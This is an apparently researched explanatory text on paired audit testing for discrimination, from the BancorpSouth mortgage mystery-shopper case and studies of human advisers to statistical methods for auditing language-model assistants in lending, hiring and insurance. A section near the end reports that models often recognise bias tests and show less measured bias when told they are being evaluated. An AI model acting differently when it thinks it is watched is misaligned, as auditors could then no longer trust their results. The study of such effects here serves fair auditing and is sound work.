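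| Branch | What the white tester heard | What the Black tester heard |
|---|---|---|
| Madison, Alabama | The minimum credit score is 620, so a score of 622 qualifies for every programme | Lenders normally want 640, so with a score of 625 a government-insured FHA loan is the "better bet" |
| Birmingham, Alabama | Call if you find a house for $235,000 | Call if you find a house for $210,000. Estimated closing and prepaid costs are over $600 higher |
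| Memphis, Tennessee | Debt payments on an FHA loan can reach about 52% of income | Debt payments can reach only 50% of income |
| Tupelo, Mississippi | Contact details for three recommended estate agents, and detailed advice on where to look | "Get a good realtor", with no names, and no advice on areas even when the tester asked |

In Madison, the bank's guidelines set the minimum credit score at 620 for both FHA and conventional loans. The officer steered the white tester towards a cheaper loan guaranteed by the Department of Agriculture and gave her a written estimate of her costs, but did not give the Black tester an estimate. The Black tester left believing she could afford a house worth $5,000 less, even with a down payment $3,500 larger and a higher monthly payment.

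Nobody turned these testers away, and a Black customer who heard the same answers would have had no reason to complain. An automated system made nearly all the credit decisions in the bank's Mortgage Department, where the officers worked. Even if it applied the same rules to every application, it could not make up for bad advice, because a customer steered to an FHA loan would have applied for one.

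The tests made up a small part of the case. From the bank's loan data, the agencies calculated that its Community Banking Department, where staff had wide discretion, denied Black applicants first mortgages 2.2 times as often as expected if they had been white. The department also charged Black borrowers about 0.3 percentage points more on first mortgages than similar white borrowers. The agencies also alleged that the bank avoided Memphis neighbourhoods where most residents belonged to minorities. These neighbourhoods supplied 9% of the bank's applications in the city, compared with 27.6% of its competitors'.

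The most damaging evidence was probably a recording of a 2012 staff meeting. A manager told loan officers to turn down applications from minorities within 21 days and to reject "borderline" ones quickly, although the bank generally let officers help marginal applicants. Other employees made racist jokes.

BancorpSouth settled for $10.6 million. In announcing the settlement, the CFPB broke the sum down:

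- $4 million to subsidise loans in minority neighbourhoods in Memphis
- $2.78 million for Black customers whom the bank had allegedly denied or overcharged because of race
- $800,000 for advertising, outreach and local partnerships
- a $3 million penalty

The bank also had to start giving everyone who enquired about a mortgage the same level of information and help.

The complaint has separate counts for avoiding minority neighbourhoods, for denials, for prices and for the manager's instruction, but none for the unequal answers given to testers. The agencies offered those answers as further evidence of discrimination. The testers therefore have a smaller role in the complaint than in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Uses Mystery Shoppers to Combat Home Loan Lending Discriminations* (2016), which credits them with uncovering the violations.

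Because the bank settled, no court decided how much the tests proved. The agencies did not publish the number of pairs or describe any in which both testers were treated equally, so nobody can calculate a net figure like the one in the example above. Four pairs would have made a much weaker case without a recording or loan data.

A regulator might also struggle to repeat the argument about enquirers under the narrower 2026 rule on discouragement, since none of the remarks in the table would lead a customer to expect worse terms because of her race. The Fair Housing Act would still cover the mortgages.

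### Studies that scored human advice

Enforcement agencies look for differences they can explain to a judge. Researchers who want to know how often customers get worse advice also need a way to score the advice, which is difficult when the best advice depends on the customer.

Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, avoided this problem by counting only advice that would be bad for anyone. For example, recommending only individual risky securities exposes a client to risk that a fund could reduce through diversification without lowering the expected return. The researchers sent 16 men and 16 women to financial advisory firms in Hong Kong, replacing a few who left. All the testers said they wanted to invest the same sum for retirement. Each played a fixed character who was confident or unconfident, comfortable with risk or wary of it, and planning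 to retire in Hong Kong or abroad. Neither the testers nor the market research company that trained them knew what the study was about.

The testers made 463 usable visits to 65 firms. At financial planning firms, which earn commission on a range of products, women got the bad advice in 14 of 38 visits (36.8%) and men in 5 of 37 (13.5%). Women who played confident or risk-tolerant characters got it in about half their visits. At securities firms, which earn most of their money from trades, women got it in 42.6% of visits and men in 39.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

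Bhattacharya and colleagues think the planners expected women to know less about finance and so to be less likely to notice bad advice. A dislike of advising women would probably have produced a gap at both kinds of firm. The sample of planners is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a paired test could easily mislead a regulator, because it would show no gap between men and women at the securities firms, which gave worse advice overall.

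*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) tested whether advisers correct their clients' mistakes. Trained testers made nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area and presented different investment portfolios. Some were invested in whatever had recently risen most, some had too much in the employer's shares, and some already held low-fee, well-diversified index funds. Advisers often encouraged the testers to chase recent returns, and pushed funds with higher fees even when the portfolio was already good. They suggested actively managed funds in about half of the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten.

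Bhattacharya and colleagues note that advisers in the Boston study discouraged women from buying actively managed funds, though the study was not designed to compare men and women. Those funds usually cost more, so women may have received better advice than men on this point.

Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) e-mailed mortgage loan officers to ask for information, varying the sender's name and credit score (*Discrimination in mortgage lending*). *Does a ‘Black’ Name Hurt Your Chances of Getting a Loan?* reports that more than 5,000 lenders received two e-mails each, one under a name common among white Americans and one under a name common among Black Americans. Loan officers who answered only the white name outnumbered those who answered only the Black name by 1.8% of the total. Loan officers also gave the white names more details about loans and followed up more often. A Black name reduced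 the chance of a reply about as much as a credit score 71 points lower.

Hanson, Hawley and Martin, in *Does Differential Treatment Translate to Differential Outcomes for Minority Borrowers?*, matched the e-mail results to real loans to test whether lenders that are less responsive to Black customers also give them worse loans. The gap in how a lender treated the two names did not predict whether its Black borrowers had high-cost loans. Black borrowers were more likely to have such loans from lenders that had been more responsive to Black names. One possible reason is that lenders selling high-cost loans have more to gain from replying. An auditor who measures only responsiveness could therefore rank lenders in the wrong order.

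In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (1999), Schulman and colleagues showed 720 primary-care doctors a recorded interview with one of eight actors, who played patients with chest pain and followed the same script. The doctors then decided whether to refer the patient for a test for blocked heart arteries. They referred 84.7% of Black patients and 90.6% of white patients, and also 84.7% of women and 90.6% of men.

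The published paper reported both gaps as an odds ratio of 0.6, and journalists wrote that doctors were 40% less likely to refer Black patients and women. Doctors were actually about 7% less likely to refer them. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (1999) pointed out the error and showed that doctors referred white men, white women and Black men equally often. The whole gap came from Black women, whom doctors referred 78.8% of the time. Only two of the eight actors were Black women, so the doctors may have reacted to something about those two performances.

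### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this kind of problem with tests in which the Urban Institute, a research organisation, sent pairs of young men to apply in person for entry-level jobs. A few pairs made all the visits in each city, so one tester's charm or awkwardness could affect hundreds of results. The testers also knew the purpose of the study, and some may have acted as though they expected discrimination.

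Heckman and Siegelman also showed that a test can mislead even when neither group is better than the other on average. Suppose a loan officer mentions a cheaper programme to anyone who makes a good enough overall impression, using the same standard for everyone. Part of the impression comes from the financial profile, which is identical for all testers. The rest comes from things the researchers did not match, such as how a tester talks. The effects of these unmatched traits average zero in both groups but vary twice as much in group B as in group A.

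If the unmatched part follows a bell curve, the chance of clearing the bar is Φ((x − c)/σ). Here x is the strength of the profile, c is the bar, σ is the spread of the unmatched part, and Φ converts the result into a probability.

| Profile | Group A (σ = 1) | Group B (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One point below the bar | 16% | 31% |
| One point above the bar | 84% | 69% |

The officer applies the same rule to everyone, but she appears biased against group A when the testers have a weak profile and against group B when they have a strong one. The same effect can hide real discrimination. If she set the threshold one point higher for group B, testers with the weak profile would meet it 16% of the time in both groups, and the test would show no difference.

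One way to handle differences between testers is to use more testers and adjust for those differences. In the Hong Kong study, the women were older, less wealthy and less educated than the men. Adjusting for age, education, wealth and trading experience increased the gap at planning firms from 23 to 29 points. But the main estimates do not adjust for marital status, and all the women were married, compared with about two-thirds of the men.

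The CFPB's practice of giving Black testers better finances also helps, though it doesn't address differences in the testers' manner. Correspondence tests remove manner and appearance altogether, but the problem of spread can remain, because greater uncertainty about what to expect from Black applicants may lead an employer to treat the same CV differently.

David Neumark (2012) found a way to correct for this when researchers send both strong and weak CVs. If employers respond less to a better CV from one group, that suggests they see a wider spread of unstated qualities in that group. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, a better CV helped applicants with Black names less. Most applications in that study failed, so a wider spread would have helped Black applicants. When Neumark corrected for it, the estimate of discrimination grew. The correction assumes that employers value the listed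 qualifications equally in both groups.

Part of the objection matters less for a legal claim, because an employer who rejects a Black applicant out of uncertainty about Black applicants in general is still treating that person worse because of race. The objection is stronger against in-person tests, where the employer may have reacted to a real difference between the two testers.

### What changes when software gives the advice

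Many of these weaknesses disappear when auditors test software that answers typed questions. They can send two messages that are identical except for the name, so differences in the testers' charm or dress can't affect the answers. Testers' expectations can't alter a fixed message either, although they could influence a long, improvised conversation. With a voice agent, like the one on Duke Cancer Institute's nurse line, accent and manner can again differ between testers unless auditors use controlled recordings.

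Auditors can also repeat a test much more easily with an AI assistant than with a human adviser. In six visits in Hong Kong, advisers seemed to remember an earlier tester, and the researchers had to discard those visits and the ones just before them. An assistant without memory can answer the same question 500 times as if it were new, which lets an auditor measure how much its answers vary by chance.

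A name can still suggest more than race, so the meaning of the cue remains uncertain. The problem of spread may also remain, because a model can use patterns from its training data to fill in what the customer leaves out. A gap could appear for customers with weak finances and disappear or reverse for those with strong ones, so testing one profile would not be enough.

Scripts still leave out the ways real customers phrase their questions, and a difference between answers doesn't establish what the customer would have paid. Delay between testing and a court case is also a bigger problem with software. The CFPB tested BancorpSouth in 2013 and filed its complaint three years later, when it could still describe what particular loan officers had said. A deployer can replace an assistant's model or instructions overnight, so the version that gave the answers may no longer exist by the time a case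 reaches court.

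## Designing a paired test for a language model

An auditor can send an assistant the same question as Claire and then as Rosa in seconds, but finding out whether a difference between the two answers is meaningful takes much longer, and most of that work comes before sending the first question. An auditor who chooses the cues, the scoring rule or the comparison after reading the answers can nearly always find a gap somewhere, so a careful auditor sets all three in a dated document before testing begins.

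### Writing the scenarios

A scenario is one customer's situation and the question they ask. The auditor also writes down what a good answer must contain. In Rosa's case, that includes the first-time buyers' programme.

The scenarios should range from weak finances to strong ones because of the problem Heckman and Siegelman described. The questions should read like something a customer would type. For example, "How much house can I get on 68k, never bought before" is a better test than a paragraph of formal banking language.

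Real documents are the best source when an auditor can get them. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request. For each of 801 applicants, they made eight versions of the file, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Eight language models rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones.

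The researchers reran the test on one model with reworded instructions, without the interview transcripts, and with a mostly white district in West Virginia in place of the Texas one. The pattern held each time. Those models are long out of date, but the same checks would work equally well on a mortgage assistant. A gap that persists across these checks is more convincing than one that appears under a single wording.

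### Choosing the cues

Most audits signal race or sex with one kind of cue, usually a name, and present the result as a finding about race or sex. Tonneau and colleagues, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether that is safe. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer or other party had broken the law. They signalled the user's race and sex in several ways:

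- a first name
- an explicit statement, such as "User is a Black male"
- an earlier chatbot conversation by someone from that group
- for race only, a version of the question in African American Vernacular English

The choice of cue often changed the direction of the measured gap. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender gaps. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32.4% of the time and the gender gap 22.6% of the time.

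One reason is that models often fail to infer the user's group from the cue. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names. In a similar check by Gaebler and colleagues, models recognised the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time in most cases, probably because the check used first and last names especially strongly linked to each group, along with matching pronouns. If a model does not associate "Rosa" with any ethnic group, equal answers to Claire and Rosa reveal little about how it treats customers whose ethnicity is obvious.

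Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't guess the user's race. OLMo 2, one of the smaller models, never guessed that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. It was apparently responding to the wording itself. Such differences could still harm Black customers, but they look more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

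An auditor should therefore use several cues and report the results for each one separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because an average could hide opposite results. The most useful cues are those that real customers give. A bank's assistant may receive a logged-in customer's name from the account data, but few people start a conversation by stating their race.

Each group also needs several names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used two names for each combination of race and sex on one set of cases and ten on another. If a gap disappears when the auditor drops a single name, that name probably caused it, rather than the group. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) notes that even a good set of names can't capture differences in what groups ask about or how they write.

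### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often an assistant's answer changes when the auditor asks the identical question again. To measure it, the auditor sends each scenario several times under each name, always in a new conversation. Randomizing the order of the names helps, because an update to the assistant partway through the test will then affect the answers for both names.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, gave a model 16 invented patient cases ten times each, with nothing changed between runs. On average, two runs disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no written criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the model's size nor its maker predicted it. An auditor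 therefore can't use a noise floor from another study, or a single figure for every kind of answer.

Much of this noise comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer gave the same answer each time they were asked the same question. A model they reached through another company's servers still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. But if customers use the assistant at a higher temperature, an audit at zero doesn't test it under the conditions they use.

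The flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the answer changes when only the cue changes, always includes some of this noise. Suppose an assistant mentions the cheaper programme to Claire with probability p and to Rosa with probability q. If each asks once, the chance that only one of them hears about it is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals:

½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

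The first part is the average of the two noise floors, and the second is the square of the name's effect. If the assistant mentions the programme in 90% of its answers to Claire and 70% of its answers to Rosa, the noise floors are 18% and 42%, which average 30%. The flip rate is 34%, so a serious gap of 20 points adds only 4 points to it. An auditor who measured the noise floor only for Rosa would find that the flip rate was below it, and might wrongly conclude that the name made no difference.

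Smaller gaps barely raise the flip rate, with a gap of 3 points adding less than a tenth of a point. The flip rate also does not show which customer got the worse answer, so an audit needs a measure that does.

### Scoring the answers

Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which customer received them. The auditor removes greetings such as "Hi Rosa" and anything else that reveals the cue, then shuffles the answers. There are four common ways to score them.

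| Method | What it would record about Rosa's answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | The programme is missing, and that is a serious omission | Slow and expensive for thousands of answers |
| A number extracted from the advice | The amount she can borrow | Misses anything that does not affect the number |
| A second model as judge | The missing programme, if the rubric asks about it | The judge may have biases of its own |
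| Word-level measure | How often "might" or "could" appears | Captures tone but not content |

A rubric lists the points an answer should contain, with a score for each. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a model graded work more like experts did when it had their rubric. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with theirs without the rubric and 0.63 with it, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Human graders who used the rubric reached 0.97.

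Extracting a number works well when the advice is mainly a number, like the savings rates that Choukhmane and colleagues used. But the choice of number matters. Claire and Rosa got the same borrowing estimate, so an auditor who extracted only that figure would find no difference.

A second model is a much cheaper judge than an expert, and it can be accurate enough. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) found that financial professionals and model judges agreed well on a range of finance tasks, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.84 (0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement). Personal advice seems harder to judge. In a small pilot in *Fund2Persona* (2026), people and model judges chose the better of two pieces of personalised financial advice, and they agreed 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

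Random mistakes by a judge mostly make a gap harder to find. A judge that reacts to the customer's identity is a worse problem, because it can create a gap or hide one. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six model judges pairs of texts with irrelevant labels about who had written them. Swapping the labels "educated" and "uneducated" changed one judge's rate of choosing the first text by 74 percentage points. Labels for sex and ethnicity changed the verdicts by at most 8 points. The judges seldom mentioned the labels, so an auditor who read their explanations would usually have missed the problem. The labels described the writer, not the customer, and the judges were older models, but removing every cue to the customer's identity before scoring is a simple precaution.

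For Rosa's case, the judge only has to determine whether the reply mentions the programme. A person can check a few hundred of those verdicts in an afternoon.

#### The limits of counting words

The career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues shows what can go wrong with word-level measures. It reported that GPT-4 hedged more towards younger men. The researchers counted hedging with a list of 18 words and phrases, such as "might" and "it depends". The largest gap they reported amounts to less than one extra hedging word in an answer of about 150 words.

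A list like this can also rank a worse answer above a better one. "You might qualify for our first-time buyers' programme" counts as hedging, so it scores worse than an answer that never mentions the programme, and Rosa would appear to have received the better service.

Each model answered each of the 30 questions only once per identity, so the study did not measure how much answers vary when the identity stays the same. The eight identities form 28 pairs, and the researchers compared every pair on four measures for both models, which makes 224 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 11 "significant" results. The researchers did not correct for this, and described the findings as exploratory. The strongest hedging result has a p-value of 0.012, which would not be significant after correcting for just the 28 pairs on one measure for one model. The audit gives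 a reason to run a larger test, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 treated younger men differently.

### Comparing within pairs

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor writes 1,000 different mortgage scenarios and sends each one twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. In every scenario the customer qualifies for the cheaper programme.

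| Who hears about the programme | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both customers | 640 |
| Neither customer | 210 |
| Only the white-cued customer | 90 |
| Only the Black-cued customer | 60 |

The answer changed in 150 of the 1,000 pairs, so the flip rate is 15%. If the noise floor, averaged over both cues, is 12%, most of those changes would have happened even if both customers had used the same name.

The remaining 3 points are, by the formula above, the average squared effect of the name plus any error in measuring the two rates. They don't measure the size of the racial gap, because they could come from names helping white customers in some scenarios and Black customers in others.

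The white-cued customer did better in 90 of the 1,000 pairs and the Black-cued customer did better in 60, so the racial gap is 30 out of 1,000, or 3 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one audit to another, is √(90 + 60 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.6 to 5.4 points.

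McNemar's test asks how easily chance could produce such a split. The 850 pairs with equal answers reveal nothing about direction, so the test ignores them. If race made no difference, each of the other 150 pairs would be equally likely to favour either customer, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) = 2.45

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. Fair coins would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.4% of the time.

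### Why repeats are not new pairs

To save work, an auditor might write ten scenarios instead of 1,000 and send each one 100 times under each name. The totals could still be 90 and 60, but the whole gap could come from one scenario, perhaps because of an odd phrase in it. This would happen if the white-cued and Black-cued customers each did better six times in each of nine scenarios, and the split in the tenth was 36 to 6 in favor of the white-cued customer.

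McNemar's test on the 1,000 pairs would still give a p-value of 0.014, because it treats every pair as independent. A correct test calculates one gap for each scenario and compares the ten gaps. Nine are zero and one is 30 points, so the average is 3 points with a standard error of 3, and the p-value is about 0.34. The auditor has good evidence of a problem in the tenth scenario, which may be worth reporting, but very little evidence about mortgage customers in general.

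Repeats measure the noise floor and make the estimate for each scenario more precise, but they can't replace a variety of scenarios. Young and Matthews point out that with six cases, the smallest p-value a two-sided test of this kind can produce is 0.031, however many times the model answers each one. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged its roughly two billion data points by the person, company or other entity under test before running any statistics, because at that scale almost any difference looks significant.

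### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose the mortgage result was one of 36 comparisons, covering several products, groups and cues. If the assistant treated everyone equally and the comparisons were independent, the auditor would still have an 84% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014, and the mortgage result, at 0.014, is ten times too large to meet it. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those the auditor reports, so it suits a broad search for problems that someone will investigate further. A regulator about to accuse a lender would probably want the Bonferroni correction.

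If the auditor had named this comparison in advance as the main test, it would not need correcting for the other 35. That is a strong reason to choose the main test before seeing any data and to keep proof of when it was chosen.

A result that fails the correction does not show that the assistant is fair, because the audit may have been too small. The number of pairs needed to detect a gap δ, when a share d of all pairs flip, is roughly

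n = [a√d + b√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

where a is 1.96 for a 5% threshold and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With a true gap of 3 points and a flip rate of 15%, this gives about 1,300 pairs. After the Bonferroni correction a rises to about 3.20 and the audit needs about 2,700. Noise is expensive too, since a flip rate of 30% would double both figures.

Auditors can sometimes reduce the noise by giving both questions the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Young and Matthews did this where they could, but some companies' services ignore seeds or do not accept them.

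### Checking a null result

Suppose the auditor had found 76 pairs favouring the white-cued customer and 74 favouring the Black-cued one. Before accepting this as the clean result the lender would like, the auditor should check how small a difference the test could have detected.

One check is to calculate the smallest gap the test would have an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. For 1,000 pairs with a 15% flip rate, that is 3.4 percentage points, so the test would probably miss a real gap of 2 points.

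Another is a planted control, a difference of known size that the auditor inserts. For example, the auditor could delete the mention of the programme from 50 answers to Black-cued customers that include it, then put those answers back before scoring. The measured gap should grow by 5 points. If it grows by only 2, the scoring method is failing to detect some of the deletions. This control tests the scoring and the statistics, but not whether the model registered the names, which needs the separate check described above.

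The auditor can then use an equivalence test to look for evidence that the gap is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand. With an ordinary test, the auditor looks for evidence that the gap is not zero, which a small or noisy audit will tend not to find. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gap above the margin and one against a gap below its negative. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between those two limits.

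With 76 pairs against 74, the gap is 0.2 points and the 90% interval runs from about −1.8 to 2.2. If the auditor had set a margin of 2 points, even this near tie would fail, because the interval extends past 2. To have an 80% chance of passing when there is no gap, the audit would need about 3,200 pairs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that shrinking a model leaves its accuracy unchanged, calls a claim of "no difference" based on too small a sample "underpowered for its own assertion".

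Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is tolerable, and a lender will prefer a wider one. An auditor can avoid some of this dispute by reporting the narrowest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own workings. In this example that margin is 2.2 points, and readers can decide whether it is small enough.

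### A test of hiring, lending and triage

The most thorough example of these methods is *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which tested 14 models on 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, based on real fundraising campaigns. The models favoured people from ethnic minorities when they rated one appeal at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked several appeals side by side.

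In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The main tests used 12 profiles in each field and 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four, with ties allowed.

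The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three fields, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). None was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In their main test, which they had fixed in advance, they also found no reversal between rating and ranking for Black job applicants. The estimate was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

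Some results came close to statistical significance. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in the hiring ratings and 0.045 points higher in the lending ratings, and neither interval included zero before correction. These models may therefore give slightly higher ratings to applicants with Black names when rating applicants one at a time. The differences are tiny on a five-point scale, and the study found no sign that they affected yes-or-no decisions.

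#### What the nulls exclude

Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as their margins, which were a 0.090-point advantage for Black claimants in ratings and a 0.067-place penalty for Asian claimants in rankings. The table shows whether the new results rule out effects that large for Black applicants.

| Field | Rating effect of 0.090 points | Ranking penalty of 0.067 places |
|---|---|---|
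| Hiring | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Lending | Ruled out | Not ruled out. The test could reliably detect only effects of 0.132 places or more |
| Triage | Ruled out | Not ruled out. The test could reliably detect only effects of 0.232 places or more |

The original sample of hiring rankings was too small to rule out the penalty, so after seeing the result the researchers collected additional lists, four times as many as in the original sample. They disclosed this and kept the new data out of the 36 planned comparisons.

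They also planted differences in the triage rankings. The method measured a difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured differences of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The controls therefore show that the method can detect large differences, but not that it can detect differences as small as those in dispute.

The study has several other limitations. Its only cues were names, which are often weak cues. It tested models with short, plain instructions, mostly with their reasoning switched off, rather than a lender's assistant with its own documents and account data. It used only twelve profiles per field. Most importantly for Rosa, the models replied only with numbers. A model could rate both women's applications 4 out of 5 and still leave the cheaper programme out of its advice to one of them.

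#### Effects of the test itself

The order of the applicants mattered at least as much as any demographic trait. Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The data are too noisy to establish that the order effect is larger. Still, if an audit always listed the white applicant first, this preference could look like a racial gap, so auditors need to rotate the order. They also need to rotate the order of the answers when a model judge compares two.

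Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their own side test of reworded instructions. Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. Anyone who runs only part of a planned test, or loses some of the answers, should check that both groups still have the same scenarios.

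### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when a question looks like a test of bias. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several appeals. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the appeals differed only in the names, and $121 when they also described different situations, which made the purpose less obvious. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect more directly by telling models in each prompt that they were being evaluated. This greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models, though the study was about models' own values, not customers' race or sex.

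Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When a request contained four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when answering in their own words, and every time when choosing from a list of possible purposes. The models also ranked all four applicants equally in every case.

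The models also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests bias tests just as often. The equal ranks therefore aren't good evidence that the models were hiding a preference. The instructions allowed ties, so equal ranks may simply be the correct answer for otherwise identical applications. Either way, this kind of comparison can't show whether a model would favour someone in a less obvious case.

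Disguising the test worked, but it was hard to measure how often the models recognized it. When the applications also differed in quality, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from the list 70% of the time. They chose it 74% of the time for similar requests with no demographic comparison, so the list itself probably led them to that answer. When they described the requests in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised requests bias tests, and 0% of the requests with a single application.

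An auditor testing a mortgage assistant can therefore avoid much of the problem by putting Claire's and Rosa's questions in separate conversations, with the cue where a customer might naturally put it. Afterwards, the auditor can show the model a sample of the questions, ask in an open-ended way what they were for, and publish the answers alongside the gap.

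## Audits of lending, investment and insurance answers

Some audits of financial answers test the advice a customer reads, while others test what a model recommends to a company about a customer, such as whether to approve a loan. Rosa's problem is with advice, and a clean result on loan approvals is weak evidence that the advice is fair.

### Two audits from 2024

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) tested language models, mainly GPT-4, with 42 prompts that each named a person. Some prompts asked what opening offer to make for that person's bicycle, car or house. Others asked what salary to offer the person, or how likely they were to win an election. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names, so the gaps they found are unlikely to be due to chance. The models tended to suggest worse outcomes for names associated with women and racial minorities,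 and the worst for names associated with Black women.

In these prompts the name belonged to the seller or the job candidate, not to the person asking. A user who offered a Black seller less for a bicycle would have saved money at the seller's expense. The study therefore does not show that a customer called Rosa gets worse advice than one called Claire. The gaps largely disappeared when the prompt supplied a relevant number, such as an estimate of the car's value, and this finding probably does apply to a lender's assistant. An assistant that gets a borrowing limit from a calculator has less reason to guess one from a name, though it could still leave out a programme.

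In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) tested models' recommendations to a lender. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from the data that US lenders must disclose and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. Models from three companies then recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

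The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were widest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. When the researchers told the models to decide without bias, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap shrank by about 60%.

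A lender could take this as good news, since one sentence removed most of the problem. It also means that an audit result applies to a model together with its instructions. An auditor who tests the same model without the lender's instructions could find a gap that no customer encounters, or miss one that affects customers.

Newer models seem to do better. The five 2026 models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no significant racial gap in lending. However, they signalled race only through names, which models often fail to connect with any group, while Bowen and colleagues stated race outright. Determining how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the weaker cue would require running the 2024 applications through a current model.

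### Recommendations on insurance claims

In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues had six models act as an insurer's claims assessor: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All six now have successors. The models were given 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photograph of the accident, the vehicle's value and the limits of the cover. For each claim, they decided whether it was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay.

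The researchers wrote 16 versions of the prompt for every claim. The gender field read Male, Female, Non-binary or Not Specified, and the prompt included or left out the claimant's name and, separately, a description of the accident. They ran each version only once, but averaging over 1,388 claims smooths out the chance variation in single answers.

Of 432 comparisons between genders, nine showed statistically significant differences, and seven of those came from GPT-4o. Three models showed no significant differences. When the prompt included both the name and the description, no model treated men and women significantly differently. The largest gap came from GPT-4o when the prompt included the name but not the description. It recommended an average of $288 more for claimants whose gender was Not Specified than for women.

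Huang and colleagues conclude that an audit limited to men and women can miss most of the disparities. Their results support testing more categories, but they used only one name for each: James, Mary, Alex and Taylor. GPT-4o's preference for the Not Specified claimants was significant only when the prompt included the name, so the model may have been responding to "Taylor" rather than to the gender field. Using several names per category would have separated the two effects.

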